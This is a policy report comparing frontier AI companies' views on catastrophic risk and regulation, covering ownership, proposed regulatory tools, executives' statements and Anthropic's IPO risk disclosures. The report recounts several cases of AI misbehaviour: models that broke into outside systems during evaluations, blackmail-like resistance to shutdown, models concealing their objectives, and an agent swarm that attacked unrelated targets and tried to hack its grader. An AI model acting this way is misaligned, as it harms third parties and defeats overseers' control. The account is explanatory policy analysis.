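# How Technology Companies Differ on Frontier AI Risk and Its Regulation

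## The companies, the risks and the terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A small group of American companies develops most of these models, makes the chips and runs the data centres behind them. In 2023 the heads of several of these companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies' leaders now disagree openly about how large the danger is and what governments should do about it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants a federal agency that can stop the release of a dangerous model. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026)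 compared the policy statements of five developers and concluded that their most consequential disagreement is over whether to slow or stop frontier development at all.

### Labs and platform companies

A frontier lab is a company whose main business is developing frontier AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are the leading examples. They depend on what people and firms pay to use their models. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that tracks private companies, put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June, with more than 1,000 of them on contracts worth over $1 million a year. If a law held back a lab's next model, the lab would have little else to sell.

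A platform company earns its money mainly from advertising, cloud computing, devices, chips or retail, whether or not it also builds frontier models. Alphabet, the parent of Google, took in $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising supplied $82.0 billion of that, or 64%, according to a Chinese report on the results, 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Most of this income would continue if a model were delayed, but growth depends more on AI. Revenue at Google's cloud business, which rents out computing power, doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes the rise to companies' demand for AI.

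| Company | Main income | Its own general-purpose models | Stakes in other AI developers include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to its models | Claude | – |
| OpenAI | Access to its models | GPT | – |
| Google (Alphabet) | Advertising, cloud | Gemini | Anthropic, SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Software, cloud | MAI | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Amazon | Retail, cloud | Nova | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Meta | Advertising | Models from Meta Superintelligence Labs | – |
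| Nvidia | Chips | Nemotron | Anthropic |
| SpaceX | Satellite internet, rocket launches | Grok | – |

Several platform companies have their own AI labs. Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014, and Google DeepMind now builds Gemini. Meta set up its superintelligence lab in 2025. Elon Musk's lab xAI, which makes Grok, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. When Anthropic filed to go public, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* described it as joining OpenAI and SpaceX in a race to the stock market.

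Platform companies also own large parts of the labs they compete with. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported from the prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.6% and Google 13.4%. At the offering price, these stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. Microsoft and Nvidia also bought Anthropic shares. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), and Amazon holds about 5% after completing a $50 billion investment (张, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*). *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) interprets such stakes as hedges, since a platform company whose own models fall behind can still profit from a lab that has overtaken it.

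These shares bring little formal control. Amazon's and Google's stock in Anthropic carries no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the share sale, one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation that owns 26% of the company appoints the board.

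Contracts may matter more than votes. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 for computing capacity, whether or not it uses it. Lichtenberg adds that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. The cloud companies also depend on AI developers. Analysts cited in 东方财富网's *OpenAI或贡献微软过半AI收入* (2026) estimate that OpenAI supplies more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet booked a gain of $99 billion on holdings such as Anthropic and SpaceX, more than it earned from advertising in the following quarter.

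Inferring a company's interest in a rule from its category alone is therefore risky. A law that delayed Claude might help Google sell Gemini, but it would also lower the value of Google's shares in Anthropic and slow the growth of a large cloud customer. The labs may hesitate to criticise firms they depend on for chips and customers.

### The four risks

The companies' proposals on frontier AI deal mostly with catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or comparable damage. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends a definition in line with California's and names four categories of risk, on the grounds that the harm in each could be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term.

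In a cyberattack, a person could use a model to find and exploit software flaws, perhaps faster than defenders can repair them. The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide someone without specialist training through making or spreading a pathogen. In both cases, a person who intends harm gets the skill to cause it from the model.

Loss of control, which requires no such person, is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A milder event would count as a warning. For example, the incidents that Anthropic wants developers to report within 15 days include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

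Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems. If each generation speeds up the making of the next, the result is recursive self-improvement. Automated research injures nobody directly, but Anthropic includes it because it could accelerate or amplify the other three dangers. The labs are also trying to achieve it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close and critical reading of the company's share-sale documents, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies automated research as the core of the business plan and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it fails to achieve it.

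Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google consider additional risks. One example is child safety, which OpenAI would leave largely to the states.

Proposals also differ in which companies they would bind. Anthropic's would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It does not distinguish between labs and platform companies, so a platform company that meets these criteria would have the same duties as a lab.

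### The regulatory tools

Transparency rules require a developer to publish what it knows, usually in two documents. A safety framework sets out the company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card reports the test results for a new model. Developers must typically also report serious incidents to the government. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out its law will affect AI governance around the world. Under transparency rules alone, the company still decides whether to release a model.

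Third-party evaluation covers two different jobs done by people outside the company. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own stated process, which is where Google would have auditors start. An evaluator can examine the model and judge the danger independently, as Anthropic proposes, with access to the most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. A company that followed a lax policy exactly would pass the audit but might well fail the evaluation.

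Certification is a formal declaration that a company or a model meets a standard. Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Developers would certify themselves to FARO before releasing a significantly more capable model. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for a yearly declaration that a developer has complied with its own safety framework, with civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

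Under a licensing system, a company needs an authority's approval before it releases a model or, in some versions, before it trains one. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences both for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them.

Under a power to block, a company can release a model unless the authority steps in. In Anthropic's version, the agency could act only on listed grounds, such as missing reports, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding that the model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. One option would require the agency to go to court first. OpenAI would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, at the center of testing, but Pielemeier and colleagues note that OpenAI does not address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release. Federal testing before release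 has so far had a weaker basis. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* describes an executive order for a voluntary framework, under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before a broader release.

Liability lets people sue after they have been harmed. The current debate is over whether a company that has followed the safety rules should be protected from such suits. Anthropic's framework rules out automatic immunity.

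Federal preemption means that a US federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Because preemption is mainly about who makes the rules rather than about safety, a weak federal law with broad preemption could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Anthropic opposes preemption unless Congress enacts rules at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. OpenAI treats state laws as an interim step toward a national standard.

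### What each kind of evidence can bear

Companies express their views on these issues in essays, budgets, share-sale documents and letters to legislators, some of which deserve more trust than others. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University has studied a similar problem, how governments can judge one another's intentions on AI. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* explains that a signal is credible when the sender will suffer politically, reputationally or financially for failing to honour it.

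Essays and interviews rank lowest by that test, because an executive who calls for regulation in general terms commits the company to very little and can later object to any actual bill. Essays are still the best source for a company's reasoning, which other evidence rarely includes.

Investor filings carry more weight because US securities law lets shareholders sue over false statements and material omissions. But the threat of lawsuits also gives lawyers reason to list every conceivable danger, so a risk's appearance in a filing is only weak evidence that managers expect it. How much a filing emphasizes the risk can be stronger evidence. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger, which fits poorly with its chief executive's essays. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported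 that OpenAI began the process of going public in June. OpenAI will face the same choice about how to describe existential risk.

A position on a named bill is easier to check, since the text is fixed and the company must take a side. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all favour some form of outside review. But The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other two over a Massachusetts Senate proposal that would have made large developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Such a position shows what a company wants but not why. A firm may back a rule because it thinks the rule is necessary, or because compliance would cost its rivals more.

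Spending on AI lobbying in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both set new highs for themselves in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). These totals measure how much a company cares about the outcome, but readers also need its positions on bills to tell which outcome it prefers.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that he would create an agency to issue and revoke licences for AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* called this proposal the centrepiece of his testimony. Fifteen months later OpenAI (2024) wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, a bill that contained no licensing scheme. According to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's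 controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to take steps against critical harms such as AI-aided biological weapons.

OpenAI's main reason was that frontier AI raises questions of national security, which belong to the federal government. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. OpenAI's argument does not strictly contradict Altman's earlier request, which was for a national or global agency rather than a Californian one. Yet OpenAI did not ask for a licensing agency at any level in the letter. The federal bills it endorsed there would have given congressional backing to a federal AI safety institute, widened access to research computing and paid for AI education.

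## What company leaders tell the public and investors about the danger

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, published a statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to become a global priority. It proposed no policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. So did Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. The chief executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

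Signing a sentence that imposes no duties is easy, so the list mainly shows who was willing to be associated with the idea. A missing name is even weaker evidence of what an executive believes, because executives can decline to sign for other reasons.

### Public statements up to the end of 2024

In 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected technology executives' statements about existential risk, the possibility that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end its control of its future. Lovely focused on the platform companies, whose leaders' views Lovely thought had received too little coverage. Most of those leaders played down the danger, though for different reasons.

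When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". He argued that people had built aeroplanes before dealing with flight safety, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. By April 2024 he claimed only that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year came close to an existential risk.

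Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped in 2018. In December 2023 he acknowledged uncertainty but thought AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, since "All it's doing is processing data". Yet he told an audience that no AI should learn without a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with never having worried. Lovely recorded no statements from Apple.

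Two platform chief executives did acknowledge the risk of losing control of AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told CBS in February 2023 that runaway AI would be "a real problem", and that companies should begin with uses in which humans are unquestionably in charge. Four months later he told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches the human mind, because he expected it to bring abundance. Sundar Pichai of Google was blunter. When CBS asked him about the downsides of AI in April 2023, he replied that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology it is developing. The programme's narrator then explained this as losing control of disinformation and fake images, a much smaller worry than the one Pichai had described.

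Google's leaders have never taken a single position on the subject. A month after that interview, Hassabis signed the extinction statement and Pichai did not. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive, has called AI an existential risk but has stressed misuse by bad actors more than loss of control. According to several sources that Lovely cites, the co-founder Larry Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" because he believes superintelligent machines would be the next step in evolution.

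The heads of the labs had started with much stronger warnings. In 2015 Altman described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In January 2023 he gave the worst case as "Lights out for all of us". When senators asked him a similar question that May, he did not mention extinction, and by November he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the future of AI named changes to employment as the only risk. Lovely connects this shift to OpenAI's approach to profitability and Altman's own growing influence. Altman's account in December 2024 was different, and suggests he may still have expected the danger, but later. He said that many of the safety concerns would arrive with superintelligence, a later stage than AGI.

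Amodei's emphasis changed as well. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25%. In November 2024 he declined to give a current figure. He said companies should measure risks as they appear, and that slowing down was the last thing they wanted to do. Lovely still judged him the most worried of the executives in the collection, apart from Elon Musk.

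### What employees asked for in July 2026

Twenty months later, Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories ask for the means to pace frontier development, which they define as deliberately slowing it so that safeguards can keep up.

The signers argue that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may therefore need the option of slowing development to gain time. But competition discourages any one company or country from slowing alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier developers together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

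They do not ask for a slowdown, so someone who thinks development should continue at full speed for now, but wants a working way to slow it, could sign. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary. He wants labs to begin designing the mechanisms for it before the government is involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI goes further in a personal comment, describing "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that companies must coordinate to slow.

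Of the first twenty people listed on the statement, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google, three at Meta, three at OpenAI and one at OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The other is Schulman. None of the twenty works at Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Nvidia or SpaceX. Most are senior or well known, so the proportions may not hold for the other 1,151 signers. Anthropic's share is also large partly because it includes founders such as Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Amodei is the only chief executive of an AI company among the twenty.

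The signatures from Google and Meta are more surprising than those from Anthropic, where signers agree with the company's leader. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote that AI at the level now within reach "will lead to unprecedented social and safety risks". Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, and Summer Yue, its director of alignment and risk, also signed. Zuckerberg's opposition to release delays does not strictly contradict the statement, which doesn't call for a delay, but Zhao writes as if speed were part of the problem.

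The signers at Google included Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, a vice-president for AI safety. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named Hassabis as one of the prominent leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

### Where each company stands in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had already sharpened their warnings in June, while both were preparing to sell shares. Both focused on recursive self-improvement, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Star. Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain and warned of loss of control. OpenAI predicted that it would arrive by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, arguing that society would develop guardrails for AI as it had developed seatbelts and speed limits for cars. Both suggested international coordination to slow the industry,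 but Anthropic attached conditions that its rivals were unlikely to meet soon.

Company leaders used more urgent language in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called a race towards self-improving models risky and favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the pace. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported Amodei's warning that an AI able to direct a swarm of agents to seize the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. SpaceX's nearest equivalent to these warnings is a passage in its amended share-sale prospectus, the *S-1/A*.

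| Company | Speaker or document | Date | Position | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive | September 2026 | AI could soon be able to take over the internet | Ortutay |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist | September 2026 | Racing to self-improving AI is risky | Fortune |
| Google | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind | July 2026 | Signed the warning that AI may outrun human control | *Pacing the Frontier* |
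| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI | July 2026 | "unprecedented social and safety risks" | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| SpaceX | Prospectus | 2026 | AI that people see as disruptive could bring bans or unrest | SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, chief executive | June 2023 | "not at all worried" about AGI | Lovely |
| Amazon | Jeff Bezos, founder | December 2023 | AI is much likelier to save people than destroy them | Lovely |
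| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, chief executive | November 2023 | Has never worried about the technology | Lovely |

The statements from Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are three years old. Models have improved so much since then that the statements are poor evidence of what the same people think today.

Amodei's public position has shifted the most visibly. He first gave a public estimate of the risk of catastrophe, then offered reassurance about growth, and later returned to alarm. His later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Calling it inevitable lets him regard the technology as dangerous and still build it.

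OpenAI's scientists have moved further than its chief executive. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, both signed the July statement. According to Business Today, when OpenAI announced in June that it had begun the process of going public, Altman published a post emphasising a different danger, that a handful of companies or governments might come to control AI. At Meta, too, the evidence of a change in position comes from the research staff. Zhao's comment is not evidence of company policy, particularly as the statement presents all such comments as personal.

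### What Anthropic told its shareholders

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Its risk factors section lists what could make the investment lose value. Anthropic made its statement public on 26 October 2026. Ortutay found that the risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or about 28%.

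In the most widely reported sentence from the risk section of its SEC filing, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed in full, Anthropic writes that people "both within our organization" and outside it have raised concerns about advanced AI. They worry that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and operate it with appropriate safeguards. Anthropic does not state that the company shares this concern, and it gives no probability. Mowshowitz objects to the passive construction and to the treatment of alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims people intend, as a mostly ordinary technical matter. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

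Anthropic's staff have been far less guarded. In September an engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed publicly. In a post quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. The company's official reply to Coxon, quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, was more balanced. A spokesperson said AI would bring "both enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and pointed to the company's testing for dangerous capabilities.

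In the 2023 interview, Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%, including one caused by human misuse or conflict between states, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes that figure as the probability that AI destroys humanity. Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone dies. Because the two estimates cover different outcomes, Amodei and Hubinger could hold similar or quite different views on the likelihood of extinction.

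The risk factors also describe more concrete dangers than the sentence about humanity does. Anthropic told investors that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and increasingly performs its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors, which is the recursive problem described in the employees' statement. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result".

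Anthropic also disclosed past incidents, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). During cybersecurity evaluations, four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened a person's private information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also said that AI models, including its own, had shown behaviour resembling blackmail, such as attempts to resist shutdown.

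Anthropic said its most capable models have already demonstrated abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It also said its safeguards are incomplete and have been circumvented. The company warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry.

Mills notes that Anthropic's success depends on having the best models, and that the company acknowledged capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Investors who want faster growth could widen that gap. The same warnings also help Anthropic promote itself. Ortutay notes that the company courts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible developer, and that it described the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks.

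### How other companies' filings compare

SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in May, is the closest comparison, because SpaceX also develops frontier models and was also going public. Its 38 pages of risk factors mostly concern rockets, satellites and finance.

SpaceX's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's sentence is in its discussion of harmful output from Grok. It told investors that if people perceive AI to be "significantly disruptive to society", governments could restrict or prohibit it, and there could be "societal concerns or unrest". The danger in this sentence is public reaction. SpaceX also named harms that AI itself can cause, writing that other parties have used it for cyberattacks, defamation and activities that threaten people's safety, and may do so again. But the discussion does not mention extinction or systems escaping human control.

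SpaceX listed safety law among the threats to its business, citing California's and New York's frontier AI laws as examples of rules that could raise costs, delay new systems or force it to withdraw features. It also warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry a higher risk of explicit images, misinformation and regulatory action. The most specific AI harms in the document, such as the alleged use of SpaceX's products to make sexual images of children, are already before regulators and courts.

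The contrast with Anthropic is striking given Musk's reputation, and it shows that a founder's public warnings evidently do not force a company's lawyers to write about human extinction. Musk warned about superintelligence on television and social media years before either company sold shares. He also told Zuckerberg over dinner, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous", according to a passage from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* that Lovely quotes.

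The established platform companies publish risk factors in their annual reports. Microsoft warned in its annual report for 2024 that problems in developing and using AI could damage its reputation or competitive position or expose it to legal claims. Nvidia gave a similar warning about the responsible use of its technology in its report of the same year. Both warnings are broad enough to cover a catastrophe, though neither mentions one.

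OpenAI has not yet faced this test in public. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported that the registration statement OpenAI submitted in June was confidential, and that the company said it had not decided when to go ahead with a stock market debut.

The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how much they tell investors about the danger of AI. Mills counted about 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But the filing from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had 50,400. Much of Anthropic's list also covers routine risks, such as the loss of key staff, dependence on a few large customers and the cost of its computing contracts.

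### Why companies list their risks

Wang (2026), reporting on an early version of SpaceX's filing, explained that US securities law requires companies to disclose risk factors, which inform investors and protect the company from later claims. If a company has warned of an event that then happens, shareholders will find it harder to argue that managers hid the danger. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

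Anthropic's mention of "existential risks" does not prove that its managers expect a catastrophe, nor does the omission of such risks from a rival's list prove that the rival's managers think one impossible. A court would ask what a reasonable investor needed to know, and that test is poorly suited to the risk of extinction. Mark Malek, the chief investment officer at Siebert, told Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) that he worried far less about AI ending humanity than about operational or security failures with financial consequences. His example was the faulty software update that wiped out much of the market value of the security company CrowdStrike, a kind of failure that investors can price.

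Disclosures about past events deserve more weight than warnings about what "could" happen, because they are easier to prove false. A false claim that four models broke into outside systems would invite the lawsuits that risk factors exist to prevent. Anthropic's filing is therefore good evidence that its models have already done things the company did not authorise, but much weaker evidence of what its directors believe about the end of humanity.

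Writing legal filings also leads companies to moderate their founders' public claims, whether hopeful or fearful. Wang found that SpaceX's filing was far more cautious than Musk about data centres in space and settlements on Mars, warning that these might never become commercially viable. SpaceX's lawyers toned down Musk's hopes, and Anthropic's seem to have done the same with its founders' fears.

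Many people suspect that the labs exaggerate danger to attract investors. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Agence France-Presse in June that the labs' talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing". Other critics, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), think the companies want higher valuations and rules that favour incumbents. But Anthropic's prospectus describes the danger more mildly than its chief executive and its head of alignment science do in public. This makes it less likely that the warnings are mainly meant to sell shares, since they would then probably be strongest in the prospectus. It does not clear the labs of exaggerating, because legal caution would soften a prospectus in any case, and warnings can still win over customers, recruits or legislators. Axios' reporters spoke with dozens of people inside the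 two labs over several months and found them increasingly frightened, but conceded that outsiders could not verify such vague warnings.

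## Anthropic's case for a government power to block dangerous models

Until 2025 Anthropic asked legislators mainly for transparency rules, which leave each company to decide whether to release its own models. In June 2026 it asked for much stronger rules, with Amodei arguing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that falls short of high safety standards.

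### Why Anthropic first asked only for transparency

Amodei's main explanation is that nobody knew enough to write good rules. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or escape human control, but it did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law could have burdened developers with useless requirements and still missed the worst risks.

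Anthropic had run into this problem with its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei writes that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. A company can revise its own policy much more easily than legislators can amend a law. Amodei gives this as the reason for his mixed feelings about SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024.

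Transparency laws gave governments a way to collect evidence before writing narrower rules. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315.

Anthropic's earlier position was also partly a judgement about what legislators would accept. Most policymakers still saw AI as another consumer app, and few wanted to regulate it. Amodei now says that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". The earlier position is therefore a poor guide to how much regulation the company thought the danger required.

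Amodei says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities, changed the situation by showing that frontier models pose real risks to banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting autonomously might come not long after.

Mythos is direct evidence for only one of the four risks that Anthropic wants to regulate. In June, the case for regulating the other three rested largely on forecasts, but Anthropic's October disclosure to investors strengthened the case on biological weapons.

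### The June proposal step by step

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants regulation modelled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. His essay outlines the proposal, and the framework that Anthropic released with it gives the details.

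Anthropic expects its training threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to become outdated, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computation. It suggests adding a threshold based on what models can do, and wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year.

Developers would first test their own models for the four risks. Every six months, they would publish a report on the danger that remains after their safeguards. The report would also cover models a company uses only internally, if they are substantially riskier than the ones it sells.

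Within six months of the law's passage, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's assessment of each risk. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry does not exist yet, and that companies might look for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. A common industry fund could pay them. Eventually a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

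The agency could act on any of the listed grounds, such as a missing report or a finding by the developer or the evaluator of significant catastrophic risk. It could fine the developer, bar it from deploying more models until it had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

This is looser than aviation regulation. The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer with no outstanding violations could release a new model without advance approval and answer to the agency afterwards.

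The framework is also more tentative than the essay. Amodei writes that the government should block or reverse unsafe releases, while the framework calls for a way to "block or deter" them. It presents the powers above as possible approaches and suggests that policymakers could begin with lighter regulation. A legislature could therefore adopt every provision that Anthropic firmly recommends without creating a power to block releases.

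Anthropic hesitates because it worries that officials could abuse the power. It suggests protections such as requiring the agency to sue for any remedy, with a fast track for imminent dangers. The agency would have to treat models of equal capability alike, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Anthropic also suggests barring the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. That would make political favouritism harder, but if the developer and the evaluator both overlooked a danger, the agency would have no grounds to act.

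Events in the same month supported this worry. US officials ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended both models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after US export-control order*. Hendrix (2026) argued in *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* that the order was further evidence that companies and officials need a more stable regulatory system. Four months later the administration had still not published its own framework for frontier models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. So the federal government can already restrict a model, and Anthropic's proposal would tie that power to published grounds and a right of appeal.

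The proposal also covers theft of a model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers would have to protect the weights against outsiders and their own staff, hire people to attempt break-ins, and tell the agency the kinds of weaknesses they found.

The 15-day incident reports would also cover any theft of model weights and any injury caused by a model that had escaped control. They would be exempt from public records laws, so the public might learn of an incident late or never. Anthropic's proposal would protect employees who report dangers to the authorities.

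The second half of the framework deals with attacks that regulation fails to prevent. For example, Anthropic wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to stockpile respirators for essential workers. These measures would help even if the attacker used a model from a developer not subject to the law.

### From blocking releases to slowing development

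Three months later, Amodei decided that safety rules for individual models were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called on developers to start pacing their work, two months after signing the employees' statement that asked for the means to do so.

Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with similar aims could cause a catastrophe. This is the basis of his warning that AI might soon be able to take over the internet.

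Amodei saw little point in a pause when campaigners proposed one in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

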